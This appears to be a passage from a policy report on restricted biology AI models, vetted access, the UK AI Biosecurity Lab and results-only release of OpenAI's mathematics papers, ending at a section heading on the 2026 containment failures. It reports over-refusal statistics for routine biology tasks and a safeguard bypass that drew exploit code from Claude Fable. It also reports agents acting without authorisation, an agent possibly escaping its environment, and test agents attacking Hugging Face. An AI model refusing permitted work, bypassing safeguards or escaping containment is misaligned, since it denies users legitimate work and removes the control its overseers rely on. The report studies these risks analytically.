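Refusals can be a serious obstacle for researchers; many chatbots, for example, will not explain which mutations help the Covid virus spread. James Diggans, head of policy and biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, finds such refusals frustrating but thinks they are the right decision, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?* (2026), which relays reporting by TIME magazine. Vetted access could lift these restrictions for researchers like him without lifting them for everybody.

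The problem also affects much more ordinary work. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the software company LatchBio, describes a set-up in which 60 percent of routine biology tasks given to GPT-5.5 ended in a refusal. Filters blocked 40 percent of all the tasks before they reached the model, and the model refused another 20 percent. LatchBio presented the tasks as part of a biosecurity evaluation, which may have made refusals more likely, and it calls its estimates of the models' own refusals preliminary.

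Under the same framing, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok refused only 14.5 to 19.6 percent of tasks designed to be harmful. If this holds in real use, a strict model can block much legitimate work and still miss most dangerous requests. Vetting users would help legitimate work go ahead, but catching the dangerous requests would still depend on monitoring.

Researchers who rely on general models also face changing limits. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio found that models' scores changed from one day to the next, and took this as evidence that companies were adjusting their filters. A laboratory could plan a month of analysis around a model and then find that it no longer answered the questions the work required. Stable written terms would be a benefit of vetted access, if the provider kept to them.

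OpenAI's protein research offers some support for reserving large general models for science. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company reports that its latest general models did about as well as or better than specialised ones on most of its computer tests. In the laboratory, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs also showed signs of binding to five targets. These results challenge Aguirre's expectation that narrow tools can deliver most of the benefit, because one general model could take instructions in plain language and switch between tasks.

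But it is not yet a strong case for an exemption. OpenAI still used specialised models to supply some sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory, and its general models remained weak at predicting a protein's complete structure. If a very large model mostly matches tools that scientists already have, it makes their work more convenient but does little for patients.

### Evidence of misuse risk

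OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind's biological and chemical capability as "High", one level below "Critical". Under OpenAI's safety framework, a High model could give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A Critical model could, for example, help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one.

OpenAI based GPT-Rosalind-5.5's rating on six tests. In one, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and added three mistakes to each for the model to diagnose. This was meant to test practical knowledge that people usually acquire through laboratory work. In another, the model had to identify which one of five similar proteins attached to its target. A random guess would be right 20 percent of the time, and OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 50 percent.

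GPT-Rosalind-5.5 equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except one on virology. It fell well short of OpenAI's threshold for designing DNA sequences, which was to beat an existing free program 80 percent of the time. On questions about virology and biological threats, it also trailed GPT-5.5 Pro, a general version that uses about ten times as much computing per answer. The restricted model was therefore not always more capable in the areas that worry people most, and its distinctive risk came from answering more freely.

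GPT-Rosalind-6 scored higher. OpenAI also calculated its score on the weapons-knowledge test with each refusal counted as correct, to estimate what safety training might be hiding. The adjusted score was 85 percent, above the 80 percent that indicates High capability. With this adjustment, the model passed the High threshold on three of four tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also lists new evaluations, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells.

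Small differences in testing can change such scores. On the same day, OpenAI corrected a SecureBio result for Astra from 61.6 to 59.2 percent because Astra, unlike the models it was compared with, had been able to search the web.

#### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A model that answers questions well may still be little help with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

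Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core task, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The trial found no benefit, but with so few successes it could easily have missed one. The AI group often did somewhat better on individual tasks. For example, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells with AI, compared with 55.3 percent without it. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

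This is the best direct evidence on whether AI helps novices with such work, and it is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. We can infer little from it about GPT-Rosalind, because later models are considerably more capable and people have become better at using them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

The trial studied novices, and vetting should keep most novices out. The main danger from a restricted model is therefore a trained scientist, or a thief using a scientist's account. Such a person already has the practical skills that the participants lacked, and might need the model only for one difficult step. A trial with experienced biologists would be more relevant to an exempt institution, though harder to run safely.

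#### Risks that vetting does not address

OpenAI treats GPT-Rosalind-6 as Critical for cybersecurity, the same level as Astra, because the two models have the same weights. A virology laboratory that passes a review of its biological work therefore also gets a model capable of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's card for the previous version describes refusals and monitoring for this danger, but the example shows how hard it is to reserve a general model for medicine.

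Vetting users also does not change how the model behaves. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 through Codex (its coding agent), a product called Work and, with separate approval, the API, but not in the ordinary chat window. A scientist can give the model a long task that involves writing code and using databases, and she does not have to watch every step. Even if she is trustworthy, the agent may do something she did not authorise, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 during the company's own tests. A vetting programme can reduce misuse, but an exempt institution would need separate protection against loss of control.

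### Anthropic's paired models

Anthropic similarly sells Claude Fable widely and restricts Claude Mythos, the same model with different safeguards. It also verifies life-science researchers, so a biologist's permissions can depend on who she is. OpenAI did much the same when it built GPT-Rosalind-6 from Astra's weights, although it had given the original GPT-Rosalind further training in biology.

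Fable and Mythos have the same training compute, as do Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, so a compute cap would either permit both models in each pair or forbid both. To let the public use the cautious version while reserving the freer one for scientists, a government would also have to regulate the safeguards.

The pairs also complicate security, because a thief who copied Astra's weights would have GPT-Rosalind-6's too, and could use them without OpenAI's outside filters or list of approved users. Vetting protects a model only while people have to reach it through the company's computers. The problem is smaller for an exempt institution with one secure site than for a company that runs the same model for millions of customers, but the institution would still need to prevent its own approved users from obtaining the weights.

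### Who should decide

Some critics accept that dangerous models need restrictions but object to companies choosing them. Connor Leahy, US director of the advocacy group ControlAI, drew an analogy to pollution, telling TIME that it is the government's job, not companies', to decide how much poison may go into his child's drinking water, whether or not the government does it well. Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman from California, also thinks the federal government should have a role. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that access for trusted partners lets the company give verified users more capable systems sooner while managing the risk.

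Leahy has a good point about conflicts of interest. OpenAI earns money from the organisations it approves, and its own Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 sufficient. The company can also change the rules at any time. Independent experts could at least check its decisions and publish the number of refusals.

But government control would not automatically be fairer. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic during a dispute over a Pentagon contract, and called the company "woke". By April the White House was calling a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive productive, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos. An official who controlled access to medical AI could treat a university the same way. A regulator would need some independence from politicians as well as from the company.

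A laboratory that OpenAI turns away still loses fairly little, because no compute cap is in force. It can buy GPT-6.2 Astra or a competitor's model and work around the model's refusals. Astra went on general sale 18 days after GPT-Rosalind-6 appeared. OpenAI does not disclose Astra's training compute, but it almost certainly exceeds the MAGIC and MIRI limits and may exceed Aguirre's.

Under a low cap with a single exempt institution, the same laboratory would have no comparable new model to turn to. Criminals and foreign governments would also have more reason to pose as biologists, because they could not buy a similar model elsewhere. The institution would therefore need stricter checks than OpenAI's, and would do more harm whenever it wrongly rejected someone. A hospital with no other supplier would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to an outside body.

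## The UK AI Biosecurity Lab: a public body that depends on company models

In October 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL), which will use frontier AI to defend against epidemics and biological weapons. The lab will receive £100 million of public money, but American companies will own the most powerful models it uses. This makes it an early example of a public institution that uses powerful AI for medical purposes without owning the models.

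### What the government announced

The AI Biosecurity Lab's £100 million comes from a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The other £65 million will pay for better disease surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab's initial goals are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to a government description reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The lab will work with Britain's public-health, animal-health and defence laboratories, and will help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs.

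AIBL will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and the third sector. The government wants it to hire technical talent and work as fast as a company, and hopes that philanthropists will add to its budget.

The companies are contributing services rather than cash. OpenAI promises £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense, its programme for vetted biodefence teams. Anthropic promises up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research but says only that it "will look to provide" access to its models. Basecamp Research, a London company, will share its own biology models.

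Model credits can pay for many queries to Claude or GPT-Rosalind, but not for a virologist's salary or a freezer. They also probably cost the companies less than their face value, since the list price of an AI service normally includes a profit margin. It would therefore be misleading to add the £200 million in credits to the public grant and call AIBL a £300 million laboratory.

In October, the government did not name a director, a site or an opening date. It also published no rules on who may use the models, which experiments need approval or what happens if a company withdraws. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reported that further details were still to come.

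The terms of the company agreements deserve particular scrutiny because the two sides know each other well. Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and welcomed the laboratory on its behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*; the headline misprints pounds as euros). His former role isn't evidence of favouritism, but publishing the contracts would help rule it out.

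### Where the models run

Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic will give AIBL a copy of their weights. Credits normally pay for using models that run in a company's own data centres or those of its cloud partners. OpenAI's credits also cover computing, which might let AIBL run models it chooses, but the government has not explained what that computing includes.

The US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories use company models both as hosted services and on government computers. In 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made Claude available to about 10,000 staff as a hosted service, much like the access AIBL can expect. At Los Alamos, OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a government supercomputer that three nuclear-weapons laboratories share. Venado later moved to a classified network. OpenAI still owns the model, but it cannot remotely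 switch off the government machine that holds a copy of the weights.

The department also plans to build its own models. In November 2025, President Trump ordered it to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and robotic equipment on a single platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. A month later, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

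The Genesis Mission therefore combines borrowed models with public ones. The department will also have enough chips to train large models. In October 2025, it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. On the assumptions used earlier for the European blueprint, a training run on Solstice would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and Aguirre's cap of 10^27 in just under four months. AIBL has announced no comparable machine.

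| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Where the model runs | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBL, as announced | The companies | Probably company or cloud data centres | The company, or the US government through it |
| Claude at Livermore | Anthropic | Cloud data centres | Anthropic or the US government |
| OpenAI's model at Los Alamos | OpenAI, with a copy at the laboratory | A government supercomputer | The US government |
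| Models trained under the Genesis Mission | The Department of Energy or its partners, depending on the project | Government or partner computers | Whoever runs the computers |

### What public control would cover

AIBL's leaders could work on a disease that no drug company finds profitable to treat, which is the clearest advantage of a public laboratory. They could also share the results with poorer countries or publish a failed experiment. But each project would need a capable model and the company's permission to use it. OpenAI has promised its most capable "relevant" models, but the government has not said who decides which models are relevant. If AIBL wanted to study how a virus might evade a vaccine, OpenAI or Anthropic could object even if the advisory committee had approved the project.

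AIBL and the developer would also divide the auditing. AIBL can record its scientists' questions, check the answers in a laboratory and test a model for errors. But without the weights and training data, it cannot examine the model's internal workings or find out whether the developer trained the model on a particular set of experiments.

The companies can also monitor AIBL. When it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. This is sensible for a product with a huge number of users, but a biodefence laboratory's questions could reveal which pathogens Britain fears most and which it cannot yet detect. AIBL would need its own agreement on who may read its questions, and Britain should know whether a US court or agency could demand them.

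Public ownership protects AIBL least against losing access to company models. A contract could stop a company from withdrawing over a commercial dispute, but the company would still have to obey its own government. Two events in 2026 show how quickly access can end.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government issued an export-control order barring every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

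Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

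The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a commercial product. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government published much less about its reasons. Officials had grounds for caution, because anyone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would have the abilities that Anthropic reserved for Mythos users.

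Anthropic had also been in a contract dispute with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that the measures the government then took appeared designed to punish the company, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug*. This does not prove that the June order had the same motive. Whatever the motive, a foreign laboratory would have lost access and could have done little to settle the dispute.

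On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected US organisations. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit its international Mythos partners, so foreign institutions that had passed Anthropic's checks waited longer than American ones.

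Fable also returned with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company admits that the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Scientists often write code to analyse their data, so the filter could have affected their work even after the suspension ended.

If AIBL had been open in June, it would have lost Anthropic's two best models for at least 18 days. It could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, or to OpenAI's models. A vaccine project that takes years could tolerate this delay, but an automated system for detecting outbreaks might not. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that programs that called Fable stopped working. AIBL should have a second model ready for any system that has to run every day, and regularly test switching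 to it.

A second American supplier would protect AIBL from a dispute involving one company, but not from a US order covering all American suppliers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so Basecamp Research is the only one of the four named partners that is not American-owned. In June, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. He pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

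### The block on Britain's AI Security Institute

The second event involved an existing British public body, the AI Security Institute. Founded in 2023, it tests leading models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. It does not train frontier models itself, so it depends on companies for access to their models.

In September, news emerged that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. Bloomberg reported that the institute received no explanation.

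News reports differ on how firm the instruction was. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, describes it as a request. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, says the administration told the companies to wait until US authorities judged the models secure. Neither report mentions a formal export order like the one in June.

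The episode is more worrying for AIBL if it was only a request. Politico reported that before the June order Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. To get Fable back, the company promised to work more closely with the government, including by giving US evaluators early access. By September, it was apparently willing to shut out a British institute without an order. The June suspension may have made the company more cautious, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. A laboratory can challenge a published order, or at least plan around it, but may never learn about a private request.

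The administration reversed its position in October after lobbying by Narayan. He announced on 12 October that Britain had kept its early access, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked whether the agreement would last, he replied that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

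Less than two weeks later, the government announced AIBL, with the same two companies as its main suppliers. Britain had shown that it could regain access by negotiating, but this took a minister's time and depended on good relations with Washington. During an epidemic, both countries might want the same model for their own scientists, which could make a British request harder to grant.

The two institutions could also lose access together. The AI Security Institute is the obvious body to test AIBL's models independently, especially for biological dangers. If Washington blocked the institute again but let AIBL continue, British scientists would be using models that no British evaluator had examined before release. The government could prevent this by requiring the institute to approve each new model before AIBL adopted it, but AIBL would then have to wait for new models whenever the institute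 was blocked.

### An institution with its own weights

AIBL would be more independent if it held the weights of the models it used. Nobody could switch the models off remotely, and its scientists could rerun an old analysis on the same version and keep their questions private. If the weights came from an American company, AIBL might still face legal limits, because US export rules can apply to American technology after it has left the country. The June controls covered transfers within a foreign country, so a similar order might stop AIBL from passing a model to another British laboratory.

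AIBL could remove most of that risk by training its own model, but it could not afford to train a frontier model. Its public grant is worth about $134 million, just over a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4. At the same price per FLOP, the whole grant would buy about 1.4×10^26 FLOP and leave nothing for scientists or experiments. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, is backing two new laboratories for basic AI research, but is initially giving each only about £8 million.

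A specialised biology model is much cheaper to train. Evo 2, the DNA model that exceeds MIRI's proposed cap, used about 2×10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $2 million at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. Data, staff and failed attempts would add to this, but AIBL could probably afford a successor of similar size. It might be able to start from Basecamp's models if the company agreed to share the weights.

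AIBL could use models of this kind for everyday work such as watching for new pathogens, and use the companies' largest models for harder problems. Losing access to the companies' models would then slow some research without stopping the early-warning system. This would be a better use of public money than trying to copy Claude or GPT-Rosalind.

If a compute cap exempted only one institution, AIBL could no longer switch between competing suppliers, and the arrangement would be harder to sustain. The country that hosted the institution would have the power that the United States has over Anthropic, and every other member would be in Britain's position. Members would need a treaty that guaranteed access, limited the reasons for suspending it and required notice before any suspension. They might also want a copy of the weights in a second country, since a host government could ignore the treaty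 in a crisis.

Whoever held a copy of a model would also have to secure it, which is now the companies' responsibility. Los Alamos already guards nuclear secrets and employs people with security clearance, while AIBL does not yet have a building.

The government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, one of AIBL's partners, would be a sensible place to keep such a copy. It already handles dangerous pathogens at Porton Down, a secure site in southern England. Keeping the model there would make AIBL independent of Washington, but if the computers were on an isolated network, a university collaborator would have to travel to the site or ask someone inside to run her questions.

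## OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model: publishing the results and keeping the model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by a model that nobody outside the company could use. This was a results-only release, and MAGIC would share its work in much the same way after checking each result. Mathematics is probably the easiest subject for such releases, because a computer can check a suitably written proof without using the model that produced it, whereas medicine has no equivalent check.

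### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, in fields ranging from number theory to computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems during an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning.

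Some of the claims would be major advances if correct. One paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. The paper claims to prove that none has a real part greater than 7/8. Another paper claims to settle a question in operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The panel had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the amount of computing used. OpenAI did not name the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI also withheld the prompts and gave only an average for the computing, without figures for individual problems.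 According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the panel stressed that its involvement did not validate the results.

### Corrections and the Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Scientific American credits outside experts.

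Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it is weak evidence that the remaining 719 are correct, because few people had read them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries most about the results without a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. As of late November, there appeared to be no public count of the results that outside mathematicians had accepted.

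OpenAI had made its best-known claim a month earlier, on 8 September, when it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI claimed to have proved that it does not, because a vortex can intensify until the solution breaks down. Its AI agents worked on the proof for about 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it into Lean and checking it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, said that the problem had "apparently" been solved but that experts still had to review the proof.

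### What a computer can check

An author using Lean writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks whether each step follows from the ones before. This suits publishing results without releasing the model, because mathematicians who trust the program can confirm that a proof is valid without trusting its author or knowing anything about the model that produced it.

They still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Suppose a theorem says that every object of a certain kind has some useful property, but a slip in the definition means that no such objects exist. Lean would accept the theorem because it would be true, but it would be worthless. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that a formal check does not establish whether a result is new or important.

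OpenAI had previously mistaken published solutions for new ones. In October 2025, one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, pointed out that the model had only found published solutions he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom could correct the claim quickly because he knew the problems well, and OpenAI needs many such experts to check whether its 372 families of results are new.

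Publishing a valid proof can also be dangerous. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 using Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and that it found some. If a model found a way to break a widely used encryption method, Lean could verify the proof, but publishing it would help criminals read private messages. An institution therefore needs to review safety separately from correctness, even in mathematics.

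Releasing only the results lets staff review them first and hold back a worrying one for as long as they need. Outsiders have no access to the model, so they can't ask it for a weapon or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. With vetted querying, as in GPT-Rosalind, a dangerous answer may reach the user before anyone has looked at it. Results-only release therefore has a strong advantage against misuse, provided that the owner examines each result before publishing it.

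OpenAI's release did not test such a review. The company described the manuscripts as raw research data, warned that some could be wrong and promised to fix errors later. It records each correction as a new version and keeps the earlier versions public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is good practice for flawed proofs, but a biology laboratory could not rely on later corrections if it had mistakenly published instructions for making a virus more infectious.

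### From proofs to medicines

In drug discovery, a model's answer is only the start of the work. *Arc Discoveries*, by Arc Institute co-founder Patrick Collison, describes Germinal, an AI method for designing antibodies that has had success rates of up to 22 percent. If each design independently had a 22 percent chance of working, a laboratory that made 20 of them would have a 99 percent chance of at least one success. That is far better than screening thousands of candidates. But the laboratory still has to make and test the antibodies, and a successful one must then go through safety studies and clinical trials, where most drug candidates fail.

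A results-only institution could publish designs like these for others to test, but this would lose some of the speed gained at the start, because the testers could not ask the model why a design had failed or request a variant. The institution could run the experiments itself, as Anthropic now does, but it would then need laboratories as well as computers.

#### The enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. Its scientists had told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026).

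One agent noticed that, in some viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for the enzyme sits next to a gene of unknown function and a long row of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's researchers then did the laboratory work. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA when the virus infects Staphylococcus bacteria.

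Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding preliminary but told the UN Security Council that it might provide a new gene-editing mechanism for gene therapy. The biologist Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. The results had not been peer reviewed, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The discovery is promising and could one day lead to a medical tool, but a faster search would not have told Anthropic much more.

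#### The Copenhagen group's account

Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and a team at Stanford University independently described a comparable but distinct system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. He was concerned that Anthropic had trained the model on that material, which the company denies.

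Anthropic's best evidence is the record of the agents' work. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude found the system by reading the DNA directly, and they traced its recognition of the repeats to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent did not simply recite a description of the system, but it does not rule out that the training data made the model more likely to flag the pattern as interesting. Settling that would require searching the training data for the Copenhagen group's work, and outsiders have no access to that data.

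Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, made a similar complaint against OpenAI. They alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, then spent about $15 million on computing to solve the problem. OpenAI denied this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

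The public evidence does not prove either accusation. Even so, an exempt institution that took questions or data from outside scientists would have the same problem, because it could publish a finding before the people whose ideas had led to it. Scientists who feared this would stop sharing their best work. The institution should train on outsiders' submissions only with their consent, and let an independent examiner search the training data when somebody disputes the credit. Patents on a medical discovery would make such disputes more expensive.

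### What outside scientists lose

A company that publishes a model's results but keeps the model decides which questions it works on. OpenAI has reasons to prefer famous problems, since solving them is good publicity and the company is planning to sell shares to the public. Some of its choices were obscure, however. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of certain questions, and suggested that the model had come up with them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine on this point.

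Outsiders could choose the questions without using the model. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an internal model in February 2026 on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge written by leading mathematicians. Epoch AI has since built a test from the problems on Bloom's website, 652 of which are still unsolved. An exempt institution could likewise accept a list of medical questions from an independent panel. This would stop it from ignoring neglected diseases, but the panel would struggle to write good questions on subjects where scientists do not yet know what to ask.

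The owner also chooses which failures to report. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried but did not publish the thousands that the model failed to solve. Sutherland wants it to release them. Drug companies have long created a similar problem in medicine by publishing their successful trials and withholding the rest, and many countries now require them to register a trial before it starts. An exempt institution could register its questions in the same way.

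Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work. This matters little for a formally checked theorem, but it makes claims about the model hard to verify. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland replied that people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. Governments would face the same difficulty if an exempt laboratory cited its own successes as a reason to keep its exemption.

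#### The burden on reviewers

A model that takes only hours to produce each result can produce more than people can read. If one referee spent two working weeks on each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, reviewing them all would take almost 28 years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. He found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The summaries alone fill about 40 pages.

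Poor writing makes the papers harder to understand. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one prominent result, it called the paper a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the proof, since an older model may fail to follow a correct argument, but Lee could not ask the model that had written it. If mathematicians could ask that model to explain a step or try a simpler case, a confusing paper would be less of an obstacle, and they might think of better questions.

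OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on the results and to improve the writing in future releases. Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested the simpler step of publishing the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. An exempt institution should go further and limit each release to what outside experts have time to check. In medicine, the number of laboratories and trial patients would often be the limit, so a larger model would not necessarily bring more treatments.

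### Publishing tools as well as findings

An owner can restore some of the lost exchange by publishing software that scientists run themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic used an internal research model to improve more than 30 open-source programs for predicting and designing proteins and other biological molecules. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that the work took just under four weeks and made the programs about four times faster on average. The company published all the code.

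The savings could be large for a small laboratory. In an earlier project, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each protein target. If the whole cost fell fourfold, matching the speed-up, the same work would cost up to about $2,500. Biologists can now run the faster programs on their own questions as often as they like, without access to the research model.

Releasing faster code might be the most useful form of results-only release for medicine. It also avoids a problem with distillation under Aguirre's rules, because producing faster code does not require training a new model on the larger one's output. But a program that designs helpful proteins with less computing power may also do the same for harmful ones, and its owner cannot see what people do with it. Reviewers would have to judge the uses of a tool in advance, which is harder than judging a single finding.

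### The model inside the company

Keeping a model from customers can also be temporary. OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra around the beginning of August 2026 and began selling GPT-6 Astra about a month later. It says it is working to release the newer model responsibly, but has given no date. An exempt institution would need to share only its model's results for years, while commercial pressure gives a company a reason to release the model itself.

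The published papers do not show how well OpenAI protects the model from theft or from misuse by its own staff. Publishing the results also reveals what the model can do, which might attract spies and encourage rivals to build something similar. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) says Anthropic and Google reported their own advances in mathematics in September, so OpenAI is still competing with other developers even though it has withheld its model.

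Keeping the model secret does not make the model itself safer. It still runs on OpenAI's computers, where agents can work for days on a single problem, and an agent that found a way out of its environment could escape without a customer's help. Secrecy can also make faults harder to notice, because fewer independent researchers can test the model. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents followed their instructions while producing the others.

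## The 2026 containment failures and what a closed laboratory would need

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also attacked outside companies during tests. No customer was using the models in these cases, so stricter checks on users would not have prevented the attacks. A laboratory that held the only models above a compute cap would face the same danger, even if nobody outside it used them.

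### The attack on Hugging Face

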